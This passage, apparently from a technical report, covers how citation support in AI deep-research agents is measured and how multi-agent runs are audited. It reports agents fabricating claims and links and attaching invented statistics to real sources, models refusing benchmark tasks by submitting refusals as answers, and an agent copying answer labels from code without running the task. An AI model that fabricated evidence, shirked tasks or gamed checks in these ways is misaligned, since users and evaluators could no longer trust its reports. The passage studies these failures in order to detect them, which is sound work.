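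Some model interfaces return the location of the evidence along with the answer. Onweller and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Citations API gives character-level positions in the source document. A program can use these positions to copy the passage directly instead of relying on the model to quote it correctly. The positions are useful only with the exact version of the document the model received, which is another reason to store that version. Even a precise position can point to a passage that doesn't support the statement.

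Showing the model more of the source seems to help it support its claims with citations. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which used one small model throughout, the share of cited claims with real support rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw more of the retrieved text. But the model still cited only about 40% of the right sources, because its search hadn't found the others.

### Nine relations between evidence and output

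A link in a trace can mean several things. Wang and colleagues define nine relations in their survey of provenance and sort them into four families by how an inspector can establish them. The examples are from the updated brief.

| Family and how to establish it | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic support:** read both texts | Support | The amending regulation justifies the first date in the brief. |
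| | Contradict | A blog post gives 2 August 2026 as the current date, while the regulation gives 2 December 2027. |
| | Invalidate | The regulation makes the original Article 113 unusable as evidence of the current dates. |
| **Content derivation:** compare the texts for copying or rewriting | Derive | The page reader's note condenses the Commission's page. |
| **Causal dependence:** rerun with a change, unless the harness started the step itself | Trigger | The missing AKOS page makes the agent search for another. |
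| | Depend-on | Call 12 would have requested a different address if last year's log had contained one. |
| **Procedural dependence:** read the log | Use | The harness passes the Commission's page to the writer. |
| | Generate | A model call produces the new brief. |
| | Update | A new status replaces the old one in the evidence log. |

Invalidate needs more than a conflict between two texts. The newer source must also have at least as much authority as the older one.

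"Used" doesn't mean "supports", since the harness records *Use* even for a page about a different law.

A page may not support a note taken directly from it. For example, if the page reader shortened "high-risk systems in Annex III areas" to "all high-risk systems", the note would wrongly include product systems, which have a later date.

A model's citations can disagree with a judge's verdicts in two ways. Wang and colleagues call it a citation error when the model cites a source that doesn't support the claim, and an attribution gap when a source supports the claim but the model doesn't cite it. Judges need to agree beforehand how strongly a passage must support a claim, or they will reach different verdicts on the same texts.

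### Citation recall and precision

Suppose a report contains ten statements that need a citation. Six have nine citations between them, and each citation supports its statement. Three have one citation each, which doesn't support the statement. The last has no citation.

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their cited sources support: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their statements: 9 of 12, or 75%.

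The same report would get different scores under different papers' scoring methods. For the table, also assume that the report's sources could have supplied 18 accurate citations, that the report includes nine of the 20 correct citations in an answer key, and that two of the three failed citations lead to relevant passages.

| Source | Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | Citation faithfulness: supported claims among those with a citation | 6/9 | 67% |
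| Chen and colleagues | Claim groundedness: supported claims among all claims | 6/10 | 60% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citation thoroughness: accurate citations among all those the sources allowed | 9/18 | 50% |
| Saxena and colleagues | Citation recall: citations in the answer key that the report found | 9/20 | 45% |
| *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) | Citation precision: cited passages with relevant information | 11/12 | 92% |

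Papers also differ in how they judge statements that need several sources. The opening sentence of the original brief is correct, but it draws on three rows of the evidence log, none of which supports all of it. A judge who read the rows together would accept the sentence. Onweller and colleagues judge each pair of statement and source separately, so their method could count three failed citations for this correct sentence.

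Whether partial support counts makes an even larger difference to the score. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers and trial records in answers to biomedical questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. The remaining 15.9% of citations pointed to the wrong paper. The same answers therefore score 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too.

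### How often cited sources support the text

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents with web search. They fetched each cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the statement's facts. A model made the last two judgements. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. Four of the 11 show the range:

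| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and finds pages on the right subject could easily trust the report too much.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper doesn't state a limit for the judge that checked facts, but that judge scored absent or uncertain facts as zero. If it also saw only the beginning of each page, it would have rejected many facts that appeared further down.

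The number of questions is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues describe 130, but some of the percentages they give for how many questions produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. Those percentages would be possible with 30, 60, 90 or 120. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it.

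In a second experiment, they raised the limit on tool calls for two models. The share of supported facts fell for both:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think that the models struggled to keep facts from many sources apart. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, so the sudden drops for GPT-5.4 may partly be noise. The experiment also doesn't show that two searches are better than 150, because it didn't measure whether the reports answered the questions.

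### Other measurements of finished reports

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. For each answer, they recorded in one grid which sources each statement cited, and in another which sources supported it. The overlap between the grids shows what share of the citations are accurate. For GPT-5, this was 79.1% in deep research mode and 31.4% with ordinary web search.

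In a sample of 100, the model judge's support verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with human labels. The evaluation also left out about 15% of pages because its software couldn't read them.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's average report had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, yet its listed sources supported almost none of its seven or so relevant statements. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to irrelevant statements.

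In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested research systems on 100 questions. They found that 71% of citations from OpenAI's system fully supported the statements they were attached to, compared with 69% from Qwen's, 56% from Perplexity's and 55% from Google's Gemini. They used an automated judge and adjusted its instructions until its scores were close to those of three experts. But they used only Qwen's reports to make these adjustments, and several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

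Chen and colleagues found that, in first drafts by OpenAI's research agent, sources supported 64% to 80% of the claims that had citations, but only 29% to 41% when uncited claims were included.

Results for newer systems are harder to compare. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reports citation-quality scores of 67.3 for Claude's research system with Opus 5, 64.4 for ChatGPT's with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.7 for Gemini's with Gemini 3.7 Flash. These appear to be rubric scores rather than the percentage of citations that support their claims. The test was also run by the makers of a competing system.

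The most encouraging recent result comes from *DealsFlow* (2026), which tested a system that writes reports on start-ups for investors and requires evidence at set points. Two human reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports. The sources fully supported 84.2% of the claims and at least partly supported 93.3%. The reviewers agreed on 92.9% of the claims before discussing them. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction.

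### Invented addresses

A reader can check whether a page supports a claim only if the page exists. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and research agents on one set of questions and from three models on another. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open.

For the first set, they also searched for each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. If the archive had no copy, they classified the link as invented. By this test, 3% to 13% of all links were invented. Of the links from OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% were broken, but only 3.5% were invented. Of those from Google's agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.5% were broken and 13.3% were invented.

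Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented links as lower bounds, but the true share could be lower because a real page that disappeared before the archive could copy it would count as invented.

They then gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

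### How the checker affects the result

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied five automatic checkers to the same scientific answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending only on the checker.

On 208 claims labelled by people, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of supported claims but caught only 54% of unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of supported ones. Much of the 18% may therefore be false alarms, while the 3% is probably an undercount.

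Three of the checkers mostly agreed on which citations were good, but when one flagged citations as bad, another accepted 60% to 80% of them. Goo and colleagues warn that giving a checker only the start of a passage raises the share marked unsupported severalfold. A published support rate is hard to interpret without knowing which checker was used, how much text it was given and its error rates on human-labelled examples.

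An imperfect checker can still be useful if the developer chooses its threshold carefully. Suppose a checker scores each citation by how likely it is to be supported, and a developer has 99 citations that people have judged unsupported. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, the developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between and after theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

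The method depends heavily on how closely the examples used to set the threshold resemble the citations being checked. When Goo and colleagues set a 90% threshold using passages that were easy to recognise as wrong, it caught only 37% of harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Using harder examples to set the threshold restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more citations.

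### What to do with unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models might do better if they cited more selectively, but they didn't test this by telling a model to cite less. Comparisons between models give mixed evidence. In Rao and colleagues' second set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 links per question, and 4.2% were broken. GPT-5.1 gave 46 per question, and 8.5% were broken. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of broken links, 9.4%, with only 28 links per question.

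Removing bad citations can also make a report look better without improving its evidence. In the example with ten statements, deleting the three citations that don't support their statements raises precision from 75% to 100%. Recall stays at 60% because four statements still have no support.

Deleting those four statements as well would raise recall to 100%. But some might be true and supported by a source the report didn't cite. The checker might also be wrong. Even the most lenient checker in Goo and colleagues' test would have deleted a tenth of the supported claims.

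A better sequence is to look for other evidence first, then mark any claim that still lacks support. Goo and colleagues' software searches the other retrieved passages for one that matches the claim, then checks whether that passage supports the claim. In a test where a suitable passage always existed, a simple word search ranked it first 69% of the time. In real answers, most flagged claims had no support in any retrieved passage, so the software marked them as unverified and left them for a person to review.

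The software should add that mark itself, because models may leave an unsupported claim unchanged when a check finds nothing. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined 33 unsupported claims by a Qwen model. The model corrected all 33 when a check returned evidence against them, but changed none when the check returned no information. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, automatic checking reduced the number of errors by ten and turned no correct answers into wrong ones.

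Rewording is often enough to fix a partly supported claim. Of the 29 corrections in *DealsFlow*, 12 qualified an overstated or partly supported claim, eight removed or replaced an unsupported one, six added an important issue the report had missed, and three repaired citations.

Any later edit can break the links again. When Chen and colleagues asked research agents to revise their reports, citation quality usually fell, even when they asked only for formatting changes. Those requests reduced the share of cited claims that were supported by 9 to 20 percentage points for OpenAI's agent and by 30 to 36 points for Perplexity's. A pipeline should therefore check citations after the last edit and compare each claim with its earlier record to find any that changed.

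## Auditing a finished run and finding where it went wrong

A citation check can show that a statement in a brief lacks support, but not which agent is responsible. The writing agent may have made the statement up or repeated a mistake from its notes. To find out, an auditor traces the statement back through the run and compares each agent's input and output.

### Working backwards from a doubtful statement

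Suppose the updated brief says that the AI Act's logging duties apply to all high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. A reader remembers that product systems had a later date and asks for an audit. The auditor opens the statement's evidence record, finds the agents that handled the claim, and checks them in reverse order:

| Agent | Received | Wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | The page reader's note | "The duties apply to all high-risk systems from 2 December 2027." | Pass: the sentence matches the note |
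| Page reader | "The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III areas apply from 2 December 2027." | "The rules apply to all high-risk systems from 2 December 2027." | Fail: the note drops "in Annex III areas" |

The error began with the page reader. If the note had matched the page, the auditor would have compared the page with the regulation, since the page itself might have been wrong.

Judging each agent only against its own inputs keeps the work manageable, because the auditor compares a sentence with one note instead of every page in the run. It also avoids blaming the writer for a mistake in its inputs. But the writer is partly at fault here, because it also had last year's evidence log, which gives the later date for product systems, and it ignored the conflict. A test that looks only for support would miss this.

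The same procedure works for actions. If an agent emailed the wrong person, the auditor starts with the address in the tool call, looks for it in the text the agent had read, and checks how it got into that text.

After finding the faulty step, the auditor should search forward for everything else that used its output, since other sentences may depend on it too. Comparing the trace with the plan is a better way to find omissions than working backwards, because a missing topic has no statement to start from.

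### Testing one agent at a time

Hirsch and colleagues automated this procedure for deep research systems. For each sentence an agent wrote, a model acting as judge (GPT-5 mini) looks for four types of error in turn:

1. **Hallucination.** The judge collects every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the agent has hallucinated.
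2. **Uncited input reliance.** The judge sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. **Uncited output.** The cited passages support the sentence, but the sentence has no citation of its own.
4. **Insufficient citations.** The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these don't fully support it, the agent left out a citation it needed.

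In one case of insufficient citations, an AI-Q researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited gave the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents the researcher had read.

A hallucination in this sense can be true. In a sentence about a Japanese study of food safety, AI-Q's orchestrator added details that no other agent had given it, but the study does discuss some of them. The model may have remembered the study from training.

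To trace an error, the software finds a sentence in the finished report that needs a citation but lacks adequate support. It then tests the agent that wrote the report. If that agent fails, the software attributes the error to it and stops. If the agent passes, the software moves to whichever agent wrote the supporting passages and repeats the test, until it finds a failure or reaches an original web page.

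This stopping rule can hide earlier mistakes. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the software reports the orchestrator's uncited output as the failure and never tests the researcher. An auditor working by hand should therefore continue past the first failure they find.

### Which agents made the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and a third open-source system, TrajectoryKit, on 20 questions. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question, which gave 110 to 200 samples per agent. These are the shares that contained a mistake:

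| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that worked on one page at a time did best. Most agents that combined several sources made mistakes in a large share of their sentences.

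The researchers' notes were AI-Q's least reliable output, but the tracing method attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researchers. Many of the researchers' mistakes never reached a report, and the stopping rule may also have inflated the orchestrator's share. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors and the reporter for the rest.

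About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hallucinations made up 11% of the errors for MS-Agent and 95% for TrajectoryKit, whose orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for every task, which probably explains much of the difference, but Hirsch and colleagues did not test the same system with different models.

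The diagnosis led to two repairs to AI-Q. The first gave the orchestrator extracts instead of the researchers' notes. The second was a single instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall by about five percentage points, though both gains are uncertain. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

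To check the method, two annotators labelled 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The software's label matched the human label in 76% of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement score (kappa) of 0.62. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.71 before the third resolved their differences.

Errors can build up when a trace passes through several agents. If each verdict were independently right 76% of the time, two in a row would both be right 58% of the time. That figure somewhat understates the chance of finding the responsible agent, because confusing two kinds of citation mistake would still lead to the same agent. A person should still confirm the result before anyone redesigns a pipeline because of it.

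### What goes wrong earlier in a run

Some mistakes happen before an agent writes anything. It may misread the question or overlook its best search result. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined whole runs by six research agents, five of them commercial. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions and covers four kinds of failure:

- claims that the retrieved pages don't support, or that cite the wrong page
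- plans that stray from the question or ignore one of its conditions
- relevant search results that the agent retrieved but didn't use
- later actions that build on an earlier hallucination

The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims and cited the wrong page for another 7% to 21%. No agent did best at everything. Salesforce's agent had one of the lower fabrication rates, but it cited the wrong page most often and ignored 28% of the questions' conditions, compared with 4% for OpenAI's. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the questions because they had caused many hallucinations in two other agents.

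The other 25 questions were solvable puzzles altered so that they had no answer. The correct response was to say that no answer existed, which Google's Gemini agent never did. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of these questions but failed to answer any of the 25 solvable puzzles in the benchmark. An auditor who saw only the impossible questions might mistake an agent that usually gives up for a careful one.

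Zhan and colleagues conclude that early errors lead to later ones. For Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that the researchers linked to later errors occurred in the first third of the run. However, their software linked two false claims if one implied the other, which doesn't show that one caused the other, since both could have come from the same bad page. By a stricter measure, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination.

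The agents also relied heavily on their first search results and often ignored evidence that appeared in only a few passages. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An auditor should look at relevant results that appeared late or only once, since an agent may have retrieved the right answer and ignored it.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of error labels. They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, which produced 2,790 runs, and divided each run into segments such as a search or a comparison. Two models proposed errors, and human experts accepted or rejected them and added others. A segment counted as an error only if it contained a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer, so a failed search or a tentative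 guess didn't count.

About 68% of the runs contained an error, as did 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. Missing evidence was the most common fault, but several rarer ones, such as skipping a check or misunderstanding a condition in the question, were more closely associated with failure. Searching introduced few errors for how often agents did it. Making decisions and writing the final answer were much riskier, so an auditor with little time should probably start there.

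Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, found that the most common error depends on the system. They used GPT-5 to label 100 runs from each of two research frameworks. A run could have several errors:

| Error | open-deep-research | step-deep-research |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drifting from the user's goal or instructions | 51 | 7 |
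| Adding claims that the sources don't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignoring conflicts between sources or relying too much on one | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The frameworks used different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the model. GPT-5 graded the reports and was also the model in open-deep-research, so that system's scores may be too high.

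The same study shows why counting failed tool calls is a poor way to find bad runs. A smaller model, MiroThinker-30B, made a tool or search error in 72% of its steps on GAIA but still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, it made such errors in 25% of its steps but answered only 17% of the questions correctly. BrowseComp's questions are harder, and agents can often recover from a failed call by trying another.

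### How well models find the faulty step

These studies build on three earlier datasets. MAST sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types and covers more than 1,600 traces, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). TRAIL contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Who&When identifies the agent and the step responsible for the failure in each of 184 traces. *CatchBench* (2026) reports these sizes for TRAIL and Who&When. It also describes a successor to Who&When with 12,326 runs, in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors.

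Models are much better at naming the agent responsible for a failure than at finding the step where it went wrong. On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). A developer who knows only which agent failed might rewrite its prompt to fix the wrong problem.

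Errors are also hard to locate in longer traces from real runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 143 TRAIL traces with about 32 steps each. GPT-4o never identified the exact step where a run went wrong, and it came within two steps in 18% of traces. Always choosing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the coding traces.

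Newer models do better. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the exact step with the mistake in 21.9% of software engineering runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.8% and 45.8%. An auditor who read the step GPT-5.5 named and the three steps on either side would therefore find the mistake about half the time. The latest models may be better, but a developer should test them on runs with known errors before relying on them.

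Wang, Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, TELBench, from 1,000 of their labelled runs, which have about 12 segments each. When four models each read a whole run and listed its errors, they found the first error in 10% to 16% of cases. Picking a segment at random would find it about 8% of the time.

The paper's own method, DRIFT, tracks claims through the run instead of judging each segment separately. One agent lists the claims and notes where each first appeared, where the research agent began to treat it as settled, and which later segments used it. A second agent checks whether anything in the trace supports each claim. A third marks the segments that adopted or reused an unsupported claim.

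A research agent can harmlessly search for a person's name to test a hunch. If it then treats that person as the answer without evidence, DRIFT marks the segment where it did so. DRIFT found the first error in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the model, but in at most 12% of the harder runs. Every run in TELBench contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a method would wrongly flag a sound run.

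Existing benchmarks also test only parts of an audit. In their survey of provenance, Wang and colleagues listed 25 benchmarks and found none that covers the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, its effects on the outside world, and any repair. Their list isn't exhaustive, so such a benchmark may exist elsewhere. They argue that to fill the gap, researchers would need to release replayable runs with labels for the relations between steps, rather than write more tasks of the usual kind.

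### Testing whether a step caused the failure

Blaming a step for a failure implies that the run would have ended differently if that step had gone differently. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. But judges usually estimate which step that is by reading the trace, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

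A trace can show that a fault was present, but not that it caused the failure. The MAST paper found that poor verification was also common in successful runs. If agents skip a check in 60% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones, skipping it doesn't explain why some runs fail.

A direct test is to change the step, rerun everything after it and compare the results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) expresses the effect of a step as:

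effect = result with the step − result without it

Suppose an auditor reruns the updated brief 20 times from the page reader's faulty note and 20 times from a corrected one. The brief is right in 5 of the first 20 runs and 16 of the second 20. The effect of the fault is 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55, a drop of 55 percentage points in the success rate. Without the reruns from the faulty note, the auditor might credit the correction with a success that was just luck.

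Several systems automate such tests. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and checks whether the run now succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose the step again and measures how the range of outcomes changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its developer validated it only on two artificial examples where the true cause was known.

Changing one step at a time can miss faults that overlap. Suppose a run contains two errors, and either one is enough to ruin the answer. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so each appears harmless. Causal Agent Replay handles this with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be corrected. In this example, the first correction has no effect and the second fixes the answer. Each error is corrected second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the blame.

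A fair test also has to restore the agent's environment. If an agent deleted a file because of a false note, correcting the note without restoring the file creates a situation that could never have happened.

Even a careful snapshot of a run can leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states partway through a set of tasks in which tools failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued from it with a fixed program instead of a model. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

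The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 replays matched the original run. An auditor should compare an unchanged replay with the original run, because comparing replays with each other would not have revealed this problem. Checking only the final score would not have revealed it either, because the program could retry failed calls and the score never changed.

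Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise results from experiments of this kind. In one, researchers took a false claim from a model's earlier reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user or a tool. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In another, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started with a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

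The main drawback is the number of reruns required. Testing each of the 20 tool calls in the updated brief with 20 reruns would take 400 reruns, plus those for comparison. Tracing the error backwards first, then rerunning only the one or two steps that seem to have caused it, takes far fewer.

### Reading many transcripts

Some faults are hard to recognise until someone has read several runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a hacking test in which models scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read a few transcripts (traces in readable form) and found that models were refusing the tasks. A keyword search would have missed some refusals because the models worded them differently.

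For larger collections, developers use a model to search every transcript for a pattern. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier reviews that did this. One used the tool Docent on 21,730 runs and found that an agent built for τ-bench had access to leaked data. Another, by the UK AI Security Institute, covered 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal as its answer, which the benchmark would have counted as an ordinary failure.

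Mohl and colleagues used the open-source library Inspect Scout to build their own searches, called scanners, for four flaws in benchmarks: leaked answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats and questions whose answers an agent could guess. The scanners found problems in five widely used benchmarks. In one CORE-Bench task, for example, an agent was supposed to run three scripts and read two labels from the resulting graph. The labels were already in the code that drew the graph, so the agent copied them without running anything.

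The scanners' accuracy varied widely:

| Scanner | Real flaws found | Sound runs correctly passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guessable questions, GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% |
| Leaked answers, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Broken tools, GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% |
| Broken tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% |

Because broken tools were rare in these transcripts, only about one in six flags from even GPT-5.4's scanner was correct, judging by its scores. The human graders could see the scanners' verdicts while they worked, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

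An auditor who finds no flaws needs to know whether they have read enough transcripts. Suppose a flaw affects 5% of runs and a person notices it 80% of the time. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of revealing the flaw, and the chance of missing it in all 75 of 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A scanner that catches the flaw half the time would need about 120 transcripts for the same assurance. Mohl and colleagues recommend roughly these numbers.

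A single run can also be too long for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that puts a run's events, token use and subagents on one timeline, with model-written labels that each link to the part of the transcript they describe. The paper demonstrates the tool on a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and 79 subagents wrote a machine learning paper.

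The timeline showed that the agents spent about three quarters of their tokens on writing and reviewing the manuscript. Only two of the orchestrator's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The reviewers also looked up the paper's references in three public databases and could not confirm 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of 69 for a paper that human researchers had written on the same question. An auditor can check the unmatched references first, though a missing match doesn't prove that a reference is invented.

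The labels need checking too. Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research, labelled each output five times. It gave the same label every time for 82% of them, but it could have repeated the same mistake. Each output received only one main label, so the tool could also have missed ideas that the agent developed while doing something else.

Transect can also show which agents read one another's files. It recorded 922 cases in which one agent opened a file that another had written, and two thirds of these files were in the manuscript's folder. In one case, a subagent opened a review after receiving instructions to fix five major problems and four minor ones. An auditor has to compare the manuscript before and after the subagent's work to find out whether it fixed them.
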